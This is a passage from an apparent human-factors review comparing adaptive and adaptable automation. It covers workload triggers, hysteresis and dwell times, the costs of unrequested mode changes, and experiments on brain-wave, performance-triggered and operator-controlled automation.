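Menu selections are a good guide to what someone is designing, but pilots also do a lot of work that the computer doesn't record. A pilot looking out of the window may be searching for a landing site or watching another aircraft. An emergency can also make the current plan irrelevant. Feigh and colleagues warn that a system that responds to an engine failure with routine weather updates, instead of nearby places to land, is a safety problem as well as an annoyance. They cite the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate to illustrate how a trigger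 can work. The example shows that engineers could build such a model of the operator, but not that pilots flew better with it.

### Combining the measures

Using several measures together may distinguish situations that look the same on a single measure. De Greef and Arciszewski combine their count of tracks with two measures of performance: how slowly the officer responds to alerts, and how often his assessment of a track differs from the machine's. More disagreements may mean that he has not had time to consider new information, but they can also mean that the machine is wrong, which is one reason not to rely on disagreements alone.

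A designer could interpret the combinations like this:

| | Few difficult tracks | Many difficult tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal responses | No help needed | Coping for now; prepare to help |
| Slow responses | Look for another cause, such as distraction | Probably overloaded; take over easy tracks |

The designer also has to choose how many measures must indicate overload before the automation starts helping. Suppose the count of tracks and the performance score each detect overload in 80% of the checks when the officer is overloaded, and give a false alarm in 20% of the checks when he is coping. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that he is overloaded 10% of the time.

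| Rule for turning on help | Overload detected | False alarms when coping | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure used alone | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Both measures must agree | 64% | 4% | 64% |
| Either measure is enough | 96% | 36% | 23% |

Requiring both measures to agree removes most false alarms but misses more than a third of the overload. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the same situation can make both measures wrong. For example, a warfare officer on a busy anti-smuggling mission may have many difficult tracks and deliberately leave the easy ones unanswered, so his backlog grows. Both measures would then indicate overload, even if he was in control of everything he considered important.

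De Greef and Arciszewski conclude that their combined model can trigger adaptive automation. Their experiments support this only indirectly. The analysis of the naval missions shows that performance was related to the number of difficult tracks, but it does not compare help triggered by both measures with help triggered by either alone. In the missions with adaptive automation available, the triggers relied mainly on performance, so the improvement in those missions is not good evidence for the combined model.

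Crystal Miller also recommends a combination, partly because her participants preferred changes based on workload. She suggests that future systems add up the demands of the current tasks, weighted by priority, and turn on help when the total exceeds a threshold set for each operator. Such a system would respond to a rush before performance drops, and it could help a new recruit earlier than an experienced soldier. Someone would still have to measure each operator's threshold, which could change as the operator gains experience or tires.

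The best rule also depends on what the automation will do. If it only highlights an approaching missile, either measure should be enough to trigger it, because a needless reminder does much less harm than a missed missile. If it takes over the identification of tracks, a false alarm could leave the officer unsure which ones are still his responsibility, so requiring both measures makes more sense.

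## What an unrequested change costs the operator

Even if a trigger fires at the right moment, adjusting to the change takes some of the operator's attention. He has to notice that the level of automation has changed and understand what this means for his work. If the system has handed a task back to him, he has to get back into it. He also has to plan ahead without knowing who will be doing what in a few minutes. There is some experimental evidence on noticing changes and resuming tasks, but much less on planning.

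### Noticing the change

An operator who misses a change may make a mode error, an action that suits one mode while the system is in another. Suppose tapping a vehicle on the soldier's screen adds a label when he is working by hand, but removes a label the software has already applied. If he doesn't realise the software has taken over, he will delete correct labels while believing he is adding them.

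Frequent changes make this worse. If the soldier checks the mode display every 30 seconds and changes come at random moments, he is wrong about the mode for an average of 15 seconds after each change. With 20 changes an hour, that adds up to five minutes of every hour. He may check even less often, since Mosier and colleagues found that operators monitor mode changes poorly.

Montgomery found fewer mode errors when the operator had a part in transfers the machine initiated. There was also evidence of fewer when the machine changed the level of automation only if performance kept moving beyond the threshold. That rule may simply have given people fewer changes to miss.

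In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues compared imposed changes with changes that needed the pilot's agreement. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four tasks at once in a simple simulator, responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a marker on a target and managing fuel. The researchers had given each of the 192 possible combinations of task demands a workload score in advance, so the system needed no sensors. When the score was too high, the system chose the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. In half the sessions it automated that task by itself, and in the other half it suggested that the aviator turn the automation on.

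The aviators understood the situation significantly better across the transitions when they activated the automation themselves. They also relied on it more appropriately and spent less time checking a task that was already automated. Some of the confusion after a change therefore seems to come from having it imposed. But the aviators could ignore suggestions, so they may have had fewer changes to keep track of. The experiment had no session without adaptive automation, so it doesn't show how much understanding the aviators lost in total because of the changes.

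### Getting back into a task

A person doing a task has rules ready for what to look at and how to respond. Psychologists call these rules a task set, and people are slower for a while after switching task sets. Di Nocera (2007), in *Cognitive Aspects and Behavioral Effects of Transitions Between Levels of Automation*, argues that changing the level of automation also changes the operator's task set. If so, performance could suffer even when the machine takes work away, because the operator has to stop doing something they had been doing without much thought.

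Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007), in *Psychophysiological Correlates of Shifting Between Levels of Automation*, tested this with Tetris, a video game in which players turn and steer falling blocks to complete rows. The automated version showed a grey outline where the block would land, so players had less rotating to do in their heads. In the longer report of what must be the same experiment, twenty people played at three speeds. They played with or without the outline for one or three minutes, and then the game either switched to the other version for a minute or stayed the same.

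The results were more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that shifts in both directions can disrupt play. Getting the outline made people complete fewer rows at the slowest speed and more at the fastest. The advantage disappeared if they had already played for three minutes without it. The researchers measured workload by how widely players' gaze was spread, and by that measure, losing the outline made the game significantly more demanding only at the fastest speed.

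A player who has just received the outline must adjust to a new way of playing, but also has an easier game. Di Nocera compares the minutes after this change with sequences in which nothing changed, some with the outline and some without. If the baseline was an average of both kinds, the gain at the fastest speed may come from the outline itself. The loss at the slowest speed is better evidence that switching hurts performance, because it occurred despite the outline's help.

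The shifts followed a schedule regardless of the player's state, so the experiment does not show the drawbacks of well-timed shifts. Di Nocera suggests that it shows what to expect when shifts are partly unrelated to the operator's state. This makes it relevant to any system that raises many false alarms.

Reinerman-Jones, Taylor and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Automation As A Task Switching And Task Congruence Challenge*, found the opposite pattern. Switching automation on and off hurt performance when task load was high and improved it when task load was low, perhaps because a switch relieved the monotony. This is a problem for adaptive automation because operators most want help when task load is high. In the same experiment, higher levels of automation improved performance regardless of task load. Together, these results suggest that leaving the automation on would have been better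 than switching it. *What to Automate* cites Reinerman-Jones in warning that changing the level of automation can temporarily lower performance.

How much a switch disrupts the operator also depends on the task. In the experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, frequent changes even improved tracking. Someone who takes over a tracking task can see at once how far the marker is from the target, but a soldier who takes back the labelling has to find out which images the software has finished, which vehicles he has seen before, and whether a convoy is due.

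The operator would have to do much of this even if he had asked for the labelling back, so only part of the burden comes from the change being unrequested. But if he chooses when to take it back, he can finish his radio call and look over the map first.

### Planning ahead

Suppose labelling takes the soldier 30 seconds of every minute and his other work takes 15. Headquarters asks for a report that will take him a minute to prepare and wants it within two minutes. If the software does the labelling, he has 90 seconds to spare and can easily agree. If he has to label the images himself, he has only 30 and should refuse or ask for more time.

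When an operator is asked whether he can take on a report, adaptable automation lets him settle the question by turning the automated labelling on. If the automation is adaptive, he has to guess what the system will do, and his answer may affect that, because taking on the report makes him busier, which could trigger the automation. To plan properly, he would have to predict how the system will assess him.

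The evidence for this cost is indirect. Hancock's pilots found the work more demanding when the system controlled the choice, and Johnson reports that the performance triggers in experiments by Sauer and colleagues sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson also says, without naming the study, that people came to distrust automation that changed modes too often or for no clear reason. These are reports of how people felt, and people could feel this way without planning any worse. A direct test would give two groups the same schedule of changes, tell only one group about it in advance, and measure how well each group decides what extra work to accept.

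### When help switches itself off

Automation that turns on when performance is poor can improve performance enough to turn itself off again. Suppose the soldier scores 66 without automatic labelling and 74 with it, and the software labels images whenever his score is below 70. The labelling turns on at 66, his score rises to 74, the labelling turns off, and his score falls back to 66. This cycle can continue for as long as the workload stays the same, and he has to adjust to each switch.

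Random variation in the score can cause needless switching too. The table compares a single threshold with hysteresis, which uses two separate thresholds. The automation is off at the start.

| Score | One threshold at 70 | On below 65, off above 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Off | Off |
| 69 | On | Off |
| 71 | Off | Off |
| 68 | On | Off |
| 73 | Off | Off |
| Number of switches | 4 | 0 |

Between 65 and 75, the system does not change the level of automation. If the automation had been on at the start, the separate thresholds would have kept it on throughout.

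Hysteresis also stops the cycle between 66 and 74, because both scores are within the thresholds. In general, the gap between the thresholds has to be at least as large as the improvement the help brings. With a gap of only ten points, automatic labelling would still turn on and off repeatedly if it raised the soldier's score from 64 to 76.

The drawback is slower help. If the soldier's score is falling by one point every ten seconds, he gets help 50 seconds later with a threshold of 65 than with one of 70. If his score settles at 66, he gets no help with the threshold at 65. The automation also stays on longer after he has begun to recover.

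A minimum dwell time keeps the system at each level for a set period, however the score changes. Suppose the five scores in the table arrive 20 seconds apart, and the system has a single threshold at 70 and a dwell time of one minute. The automation turns on at 69, stays on at 71 and 68, and turns off at 73, so it switches twice instead of four times. But if a rush of images begins just after the automation has turned off, the soldier has to wait up to a minute for help. A designer can avoid this delay by applying the dwell time only while the automation is on, though the automation may then stay on longer than the soldier needs it.

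Longer averaging also reduces needless switching, but Taylor (2012) notes in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* that it too slows the automation's response.

*Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation* (Rusnock, 2013) compared rules for withdrawing help from an operator who watches for threats in reports from several unmanned vehicles. Ending the help after a fixed time was better for workload, while ending it at a separate threshold was better for situation awareness. The model's workload predictions closely matched people's own ratings, but its simulated operators may not show the confusion a real person would feel after a switch.

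Longer dwell times make changes rarer, but they could also make each one harder to adjust to. In the Tetris experiment, people benefited from getting the outline after one minute without it, but not after three.

### When the operator adjusts too

When the soldier sees that he is falling behind, he works faster or skips some checks instead of waiting for help. When things go well, he relaxes. The software is correcting the same problem, and neither can predict how much the other is about to do.

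Suppose the soldier tries to keep the score at 70, and the software is set to do the same by varying the share of images it labels. The score is now 64. The soldier works hard enough to add six points, and the software takes over enough images to add another six, so the score rises to 76. That is six points too high, so he eases off, the software hands images back, and the score returns to 64. Thresholds at 65 and 75 don't prevent this, because 64 and 76 both fall outside them.

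Either of them could have brought the score to 70 alone, or each could have corrected half of the error. But the soldier's response varies with his fatigue and how much he cares about the task, so the designer can't count on him to correct exactly half. A system that makes small, slow corrections is less likely to overshoot, though its help will again come later.

The operator may also learn how the system works and exploit it. If he likes having the software label images, he might leave a few easy ones unfinished to keep his score low. The score would then no longer show whether he needed help. This explains why the operator and the system might fail to settle, but not how often that happens in practice.

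### Making changes easier to follow

Designers can announce and explain changes, train operators to deal with them, and limit the number of configurations. In a 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals of when and why control is moving, with ample warning before automation hands work back. They drew this advice from earlier research and did not test it. Parasuraman and colleagues announced the change in both the static and the adaptive condition of their 2009 experiment, so it does not show whether announcements help.

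Di Nocera cites research by Trafton and colleagues suggesting that preparation helps people resume an interrupted task, and thinks it may also help them adjust to a new level of automation. But a ten-second warning delays the change by ten seconds. The delay matters little when the software hands routine images back, but it could matter a great deal when a missile is approaching.

The experiment with Army aviators did test explanations, by having the display show the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in half of the sessions. In those sessions, the aviators had a higher workload, monitored the system less well, and were worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. The explanations did not significantly increase their trust either. Vogl and his co-authors had expected them to lower workload and improve situation awareness. Results were worst when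 a change was imposed and explained, and best when the aviators consented to it and received no explanation.

Johnson nevertheless recommends that adaptive systems display both the current mode and the reason for it. A simpler display might still help, because the experiment added information about state and reasons together and did not test them separately. For example, a light showing who is labelling the images might help the soldier, even if a panel explaining his workload score distracts him. Vogl and colleagues suggest making explanations available on request or only in certain phases of a flight.

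Limiting the number of configurations gives the operator less to remember. If a system can automate each of four tasks separately, there are 16 possible divisions of work and 240 changes from one to another. With three fixed configurations, there are only six changes, and the operator can practise them all. But the help fits each situation less closely, and each change moves more work at once. In an earlier experiment, Di Nocera, Lorenz and Parasuraman examined whether the size and direction of a shift matter. They found that switching from one way of working to another had a cost, which varied with the difficulty of the task and the operator's workload. Neither this experiment nor the one with Tetris tested whether having fewer configurations helps.

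O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew. When one pilot hands the controls to another, for example, both confirm aloud who is flying. Software could similarly wait until the soldier finishes speaking on the radio before it returns the labelling to him, and keep labelling until he acknowledges the change.

Training could let operators practise switching between levels, including during a rush, as well as working at each level. Neither the Tetris experiment nor the one with aviators compared people with and without this practice. It would probably help most if the rule for changing the level stayed the same, so that operators could learn to predict the changes. Keeping the rule the same is harder if the designer also wants thresholds that follow each operator's experience and fatigue.

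## Whether operators call for automation when they need it

With adaptable automation, operators get help only if they ask for it. In several experiments, people chose more automation when their work became harder or more stressful. But in others, people kept working by hand until they failed, or chose a level of automation that was clearly not the best for them.

The soldier with the four drones can use the switch well only if he notices that his labelling is getting worse. He may not notice, because nobody tells him when he has mislabelled a truck. People can also misjudge how busy they are. One participant in de Greef and Arciszewski's naval experiment said he should have rated his workload much higher.

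The soldier also has to know how good the software is. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) predicts that people's use of an aid depends on how much its reliability differs from that of manual work. People have to estimate both. Suppose the soldier labels 75% of vehicles correctly in a rush and the software labels 85% correctly. He should hand the work over, but he won't if he still believes he gets 90% right, or if one bad mistake by the software has convinced him that it gets only 70% right.

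Even if he judges both correctly, the help has to be worth the time and attention it takes to turn the software on.

### When it is best to leave the automation off

Kirlik (1991), in *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*, reports that none of five people used an autopilot as the experimenters had expected. Each person flew a simulated scout helicopter and typed commands for four other helicopters. The autopilot's top speed was only 75% of the manual top speed, and it used more fuel, so the experimenters expected people to fly by hand most of the time and turn on the autopilot before typing.

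Two of the five used the autopilot almost all the time, and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both, but they were no more likely to use the autopilot when they were typing than when they were not.

Kirlik's explanation is that the autopilot took too long to start. The pilot had to mark a destination on a map and press buttons, which took 5 to 10 seconds, while the typing took only 5 to 15 seconds. Some commands were also too urgent to wait. If the pilot let go of the controls and typed, the helicopter coasted to a stop in the air and was in no danger.

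He then modelled the choice as a Markov decision process. It divides the work into states, such as flying by hand with a command waiting, and finds the action in each state that yields the most reward over time. In one version, the pilot flies for 40 seconds on average between commands and takes 10 seconds to type each one. The reward is 1 unit per second on autopilot and 1.4 when flying by hand. There is no reward while the pilot turns the autopilot on, or during the one second it takes to turn it off.

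A pilot who switches to the autopilot for each command earns 56 units in 40 seconds of manual flying and 10 units while typing. If the autopilot takes one second to start, the cycle lasts 52 seconds, so he earns 66 / 52 = 1.27 units per second. A pilot who always flies by hand earns 56 units in 50 seconds, or 1.12 per second. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

| Time to start the autopilot | Switching, if commands can wait | Switching, if each second of delay costs 5 units | Always manual | Always autopilot |
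|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 s | 1.20 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 8 s | 1.12 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Starting the real autopilot took about 8 seconds. With that delay, switching gains nothing even if the commands can wait, and it is by far the worst strategy if they are urgent. A quicker way of turning on the autopilot would have solved this problem, but a faster autopilot would not have. Kirlik (1993) recommends this kind of analysis to specify which features an aid needs to be useful.

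Kirlik claims only that many of the five people may have acted appropriately, and his model does not show that all of them did. A manual pilot earns nothing while typing, so always flying by hand beats always using the autopilot only if he earns at least 25% more than the autopilot when he is flying. The right choice therefore depended on each person's skill, and also on how much was lost by delaying a command, which Kirlik could not measure precisely. Still, his analysis means that low use of automation, as in Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, does not by itself show that people fail to ask for help they need.

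### Staying in manual control until it fails

The effort of turning automation on does not explain every case. In an experiment reported in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could choose between manual and automatic control. When disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few switched to automatic control, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. But people did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible.

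Turning on the automation took the same number of keystrokes as giving a manual command, so people were not avoiding extra typing. Lee and Moray conclude that people were biased towards persisting with manual control.

Another possible explanation is that someone struggling to control a plant by hand may have no attention left to consider an alternative, whereas someone supervising automation has attention to spare when it fails. This could also explain why people switched from automatic to manual control but not the other way, and it is what we would expect from Rouse's argument for adaptive automation. Under either explanation, the operators did not ask for automation when they needed it most. A designer could have the system propose automatic control at that point, or take over if there is no time to ask.

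Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied these choices in four experiments with a similar plant. He asked people how much they trusted the automatic controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control. A time-series model that combined these ratings with a bias for each person explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. The biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. Part of this fit may come from habit, because such models can use people's earlier behaviour to predict what they do next.

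Lee also found that a fault affected trust over several trials. This is reasonable if the fault might return, but it can make people slow to use automation that now works. A soldier who saw the software mislabel a convoy in the morning might still label everything by hand during a rush that afternoon, even if someone had corrected the fault at noon.

This line of research calls for caution because results from simulated plants may not be easy to reproduce. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, reported a related study of trust and intervention in process control. Researchers who repeated it in 2021 with a simulated pasteurisation plant found patterns inconsistent with the original ones. However, the replication did not test whether people persist with manual control.

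### Asking for more help when work is hard

People were much more willing to use automation in two experiments reported in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula, 1998). Participants tracked vessels on a display. At regular intervals they received a new list of signals and had to match each vessel to one of them, ignoring signals that were only noise. They could assign any vessel to an automatic tracker, which then tried to match it to a signal.

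In the first experiment, McFadden and colleagues varied the tracker's reliability. Everyone made some use of the tracker even when its reliability was low, although the researchers had expected people to use it too little unless it was highly reliable. How much people used it seemed to depend on both its reliability and their own ability to do the task. In the second experiment, most of the participants who were given more vessels to track assigned vessels to the tracker continuously, whether its reliability was high or moderate. Those who used it more also tended to track a higher percentage of the vessels.

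McFadden and colleagues suggest that people used the tracker because the task was difficult and they kept ultimate control of it. If the tracker lost a vessel, they could match it themselves. The tracker was also quick to use. They could assign a vessel by selecting it and pressing a button, and the tracker handled it at every update until something went wrong. By contrast, the autopilot in Kirlik's experiment took several seconds to start and would have been useful only for the few seconds of typing that followed.

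But people did not always use the tracker well. When there were fewer vessels to track, some used it less if they had started with the less reliable version. When the tracker was reliable, some missed its errors, even though they had feedback and enough time to correct them. So an operator may hand over the right task and still not check it properly.

Another experiment tested whether people ask for more automation under stress. Researchers trained 60 people for four hours on AutoCAMS, a highly automated simulation of a process control system, then tested them for another four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet. One group could freely choose the level of automation, a second received prompts, and a third had to make a choice.

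All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise. The researchers attribute this partly to the participants, who chose higher levels of automation in noise than in quiet. This is good evidence for the adaptable position, because people under strain recognised that they could use more help and asked for it. The forced choice had a marginal advantage over the other two. If that difference is real, it may be because people did not have to remember to consider how much automation they wanted.

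Noise is easy to notice, though, and an operator whose attention is slowly fading may not realise it. The experiment also had no group with a fixed level of automation. People might have coped just as well with noise if the automation had stayed high throughout.

### How much people differ

In *Humans and Automation*, a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley note that trust, workload and risk can all affect whether someone turns it on. These factors interact, and people differ so much that their choices are difficult to predict. A switch that works well for one operator may therefore go unused by another with the same job.

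How people feel may be a poor guide to whether the automation is helping. In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation* (Harris, Hancock and colleagues, 1995), people did several tasks at once, with either manual or automatic tracking. With automatic tracking, they monitored the other displays more accurately, though more slowly, and managed resources better. They also reported lower workload but became tired just as quickly, so someone who judged the automation only by how tired they felt would conclude that it made no difference.

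Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, tested whether people's choices depend on attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks. They gave 303 students a questionnaire and selected 18 with low scores and 18 with high scores. The students had to tell lines that flashed up very briefly on a screen from lines that stayed slightly longer, and short tones from longer ones. A computer that was right 90% of the time could help them at four levels:

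- Manual: the student decided alone.
- Mostly manual: the student answered first, then saw the computer's answer and could change their own.
- Equal: the student had the main responsibility for stimuli on the left, and the computer for those on the right.
- Mostly automatic: the computer's answer counted unless the student vetoed it within three seconds.

Students with low attentional control spent 44% of their time at the mostly automatic level and 14% at the manual level, while those with high attentional control spent 29% and 30%. Thropp and colleagues present this as evidence that people with less attentional control prefer more automation. But the overall difference in the groups' choices was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

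There is stronger evidence that students responded to the difficulty of the work. They used the mostly automatic level 41% of the time when they had to judge both lines and tones, but 30% when they had to judge just one. They also used it more for lines, which were harder to judge than tones.

Even so, the students did not use the automation enough. Thropp and colleagues measured performance with d′, which is 0 for someone who can't tell targets from other stimuli and rises as they get better at it. A computer that correctly identifies about 90% of targets and about 90% of other stimuli has a d′ of about 2.6. When students had to judge lines and tones together, their average d′ for lines was only 1.25, even after they considered the computer's answers. They could have roughly doubled it by choosing the mostly automatic level for lines and never vetoing the computer's answers.

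In a second experiment, 32 other students worked at either the mostly manual or the mostly automatic level and could not change it. Thropp and colleagues conclude that people did better with a fixed level than with a choice. This comparison is weak because it is between two separate experiments. Half of the students in the second experiment worked at the mostly automatic level throughout, and that level gave better results than the mostly manual one. The second group may therefore have done better because it had more automation rather than because it had no choice. The overall averages reported for the first experiment also include answers students gave before considering the computer's, which makes the first group look worse when compared with the final answers in the second.

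### When people prefer the wrong level

Operators may also choose too little automation because they have seen it fail. An experiment published in 2025 had 45 people do four flight-like tasks at five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The automation was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable, depending on the group. After each six-minute session, participants said which level they would have moved to, given the choice. Participants consistently preferred a lower level if they had seen the automation fail.

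This preference might not have helped the participants, although it sounds sensible. Performance generally improved with more automation, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of the automation level depended on reliability. With only about 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed such a difference. The participants also only stated a preference, so they did not have to notice a problem during the task or make the effort to switch.

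McFadden and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which Morris and colleagues gave people an aid that identified targets better than they did on open water, but worse in narrow channels. Most participants preferred to decide for themselves when to use the aid, although performance was better when the system decided.

Choosing how much the automation explains seems no easier. The people studied by Tatasciore and colleagues did no better when they chose this themselves than when the setting was fixed, which suggests they were not good at judging when they needed more information. The choice may still be worth offering if people like having it, but the designer also has to set a good default for those who never change the setting.

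## Experiments that compared adaptive with adaptable automation

Only a few experiments have directly compared automation adjusted by the system with automation adjusted by the operator, and their results conflict. In one, people found the work much less demanding when their brain waves controlled the automation than when they controlled it with a button. In others, people felt more confident when they made the adjustments themselves, and in one of these they also did the job better. The groups were small, and the conditions usually differed in more than who made the adjustments.

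### Brain waves against a button

Bailey and colleagues reported their two experiments to NASA in 2004. In both, students did the same tasks at once, in three 15-minute trials:

- They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target.
- They turned pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons.
- They watched four gauges. Automation corrected most of the faults, and the students had to catch the ones it missed.
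- They kept an eye on other instruments around the screen. After each trial the screen went blank, and they had to give the current values of five instruments.

In the first experiment, the engagement index switched the tracking between manual and automatic. In the second, students pressed the space bar to get ten seconds of automatic tracking, which was the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment. Each experiment also had a yoked group. Bailey and colleagues excluded four of the 40 students in each experiment because those students could not do the tasks adequately, which left 18 in each group.

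The table gives the averages. Lower is better for everything except the instrument values.

| Group | Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | Fuel error | Tracking error | Instrument values correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves | 58.6 | 160 | 29.8 | 68% |
| Yoked to brain waves | 63.3 | 146 | 28.1 | 61% |
| Button | 73.5 | 183 | 33.6 | 64% |
| Yoked to button | 60.5 | 128 | 27.2 | 71% |

The brain-wave and button groups differed significantly only in workload. In the second experiment, the students with the button also had a significantly higher workload than their yoked partners and managed the fuel significantly worse.

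Bailey and colleagues conclude that the button gave people an extra task, because they had to watch their own performance and decide when they needed help. Most students had automatic tracking for only about 7% of the time and pressed the space bar about 19 times in 45 minutes. Pressing it that often takes little effort, so the burden probably came from repeatedly considering whether to press it.

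The two groups came from separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to the two systems. The students in the first experiment also wore electrodes, and those in the second received extra instructions about when to use the button. But the yoked groups provide a rough check. Neither had any control over the automation, and their workload ratings differed by only about 3 points, so the two sets of students were probably similar.

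Comparisons with the yoked groups also show that about three-quarters of the difference in workload came from the button making the work harder. Workload was 13 points higher with the button than in its yoked group. With brain-wave control, it was 4.7 points lower than in its yoked group, which was not a significant difference. The brain signals had no clear benefit, and a system that switched the tracking at other times might have compared just as well with the button.

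The students with the button probably had much less automatic tracking than those with the brain-wave system, which switched tracking modes around each person's average. This difference doesn't seem to explain the button group's higher workload, because their yoked partners had just as little automatic tracking and found the work much easier.

Students who pressed the button more often tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues think using the button distracted the students, but someone who is tracking badly also has more reason to press it. The analysis appears to treat each student's three trials as coming from three different people. This makes the relationships look more certain than they are, although relationships this strong would still be significant with 18 data points.

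The main limitation is that each press gave only ten seconds of help. Suppose a student needs three seconds to check how he is doing and presses the button after one check in four. He then spends 12 seconds checking to get ten seconds without tracking. If each press gave a minute of help, the same checks would be well worth the effort. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period, or one the operator chooses, might have been better.

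### A later claim about situation awareness

In 2004, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues found no significant difference in situation awareness between the group with the brain-based system and the group with the button. In the abstract of the journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), they write that people were more aware of "gauge instrument settings" with the brain-based system, a result that was not in the 2004 report.

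The 2004 averages correspond to 184 correct answers out of 270 with the brain-wave system and 174 with the button. The two yoked groups differed by 28 answers, although neither had any control over the automation. The ten-answer difference between the brain-wave system and the button is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The narrower wording in 2006 may explain the change. The 2004 score combined gauges with other displays, including one that showed whether the autopilot was on. A separate score for gauges could show a difference that doesn't appear in the combined score, for example if people with the brain-based system had more time to glance at the gauges. But researchers who analyse several versions of a score are more likely to find a significant difference by chance.

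Both versions report that the brain-based system helped people with complacent attitudes to automation. In the 2004 report, complacent students in the yoked group remembered fewer instrument values, but those whose own brain waves controlled the tracking did not. This is some evidence that the timing mattered, though each subgroup had only about nine students. It does not show that brain-wave control is better than a button, because the comparison was with the yoked group.

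### Process control in noise

In another experiment, 36 people ran AutoCAMS, the process-control simulation in which people had chosen more automation in noise than in quiet. They trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in noise. Specified events triggered the changes in automation for one group, each participant's performance triggered them for the second, and participants in the third made the changes themselves.

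None of the three arrangements had a clear advantage in performance. Participants who controlled the automation managed the system more actively and were more self-confident. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either other group.

The event trigger did not have this disadvantage, even though the system also made those changes. This suggests that the trigger matters and that system-initiated changes are not necessarily stressful. People may find an event easier to anticipate than a change in a score that software calculates. They may also dislike having a machine judge their work. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

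The researchers considered the advantages of adaptable automation marginal, but noted that it may be easier to design. That is a good reason to choose it if performance is the same, since the designer does not have to find a reliable trigger. More active management is not necessarily an advantage, because it could either keep operators familiar with the plant or just give them more to do.

Johnson's account of the strain caused by performance triggers matches this experiment so closely that it probably describes the same results, so it should not count as further evidence.

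### Supervising several vehicles

In 2012, Kidwell and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable automation using tasks closer to those of the soldier with the four drones. According to O'Hara and Higgins, students supervised several autonomous vehicles, analysed images, looked for targets and planned routes. The automation had low, medium and high levels. Either the students requested changes of level, or the system made them based on the students' performance.

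Students performed better and were more confident when they made the changes themselves, but their workload was higher. Kidwell and colleagues suggest that making these decisions kept the students involved and made the system more predictable. Miller and Parasuraman's trade-off predicts this result. The account by O'Hara and Higgins gives neither the number of students nor the size of the differences, so it is unclear whether the better performance was worth the extra work.

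The performance trigger may also have been a weak form of adaptive automation. O'Hara and Higgins describe two earlier experiments in which Calhoun and colleagues found that people analysed images better with performance-triggered automation than with static automation. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, then considered whether people had paid more attention only because the level kept changing. They changed the level based on performance for one group and based on elapsed time for another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

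So a trigger based on people's performance had no clear advantage over a clock. However, the performance trigger changed the level significantly more often, so the disruption from the extra changes could have cancelled out the benefit of better timing. Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked experiment, which would give both groups the same number of changes. If the trigger in Kidwell's experiment was no better than a clock, the result shows that students chose better moments than a poor trigger did, but they might not do better than a good one.

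### Moving a robot arm

*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (Li, Sarter and colleagues, 2013) compared adaptive and adaptable automation with a hybrid of the two. Students moved a simulated robot arm to a specified position, as an operator might when moving a payload. They had to plan the arm's path, choose and adjust cameras, and steer with hand controllers. Automation could help them avoid collisions and follow the path, either by giving guidance or taking control.

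The researchers compared four arrangements: a fixed division of work, changes the operator requested, changes triggered by performance, and a hybrid. In the hybrid, the system normally chose the level of automation, but operators could override its choice if they had time.

O'Hara and Higgins report that the hybrid improved performance and reduced workload, and that students preferred it to all three alternatives. They take this as support for hybrid triggers. Li and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, where they report these benefits in routine scenarios and attribute them mainly to excessive use of high automation in the hybrid condition. They mention a preference for the hybrid over the fixed and adaptive arrangements, but not over the adaptable one.

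If people did better because the automation did more of the work, a fixed high level of automation might have helped them just as much. It might also have made failures just as hard to recover from.

A hybrid can end up highly automated if the operator and the system can both raise the level but neither lowers it often. Suppose the soldier would turn automatic labelling on 40% of the time, and the system would independently do the same. If labelling runs whenever either would turn it on, it runs 64% of the time. Li's students may have reached high levels in a different way, but a designer should check how much automation a hybrid produces before crediting its performance to shared control.

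Students preferred changing the level of automation themselves to having the performance trigger change it. O'Hara and Higgins report that the students felt more in control when they gave the commands, and that unexpected changes had sometimes confused them. People may therefore like a hybrid because it lets them overrule the system, even if they would prefer that the system did not change the level itself.

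### The results side by side

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Trigger for the system's changes | Performance | Workload | Confidence or preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | 36 students, from two experiments | Flight-like tasks | Brain waves | No significant difference | Higher with operator control | Not measured |
| Process control in noise | 36 people in three groups | Running a simulated plant | Events or performance | No clear difference | Highest with the performance trigger | More self-confidence with operator control |
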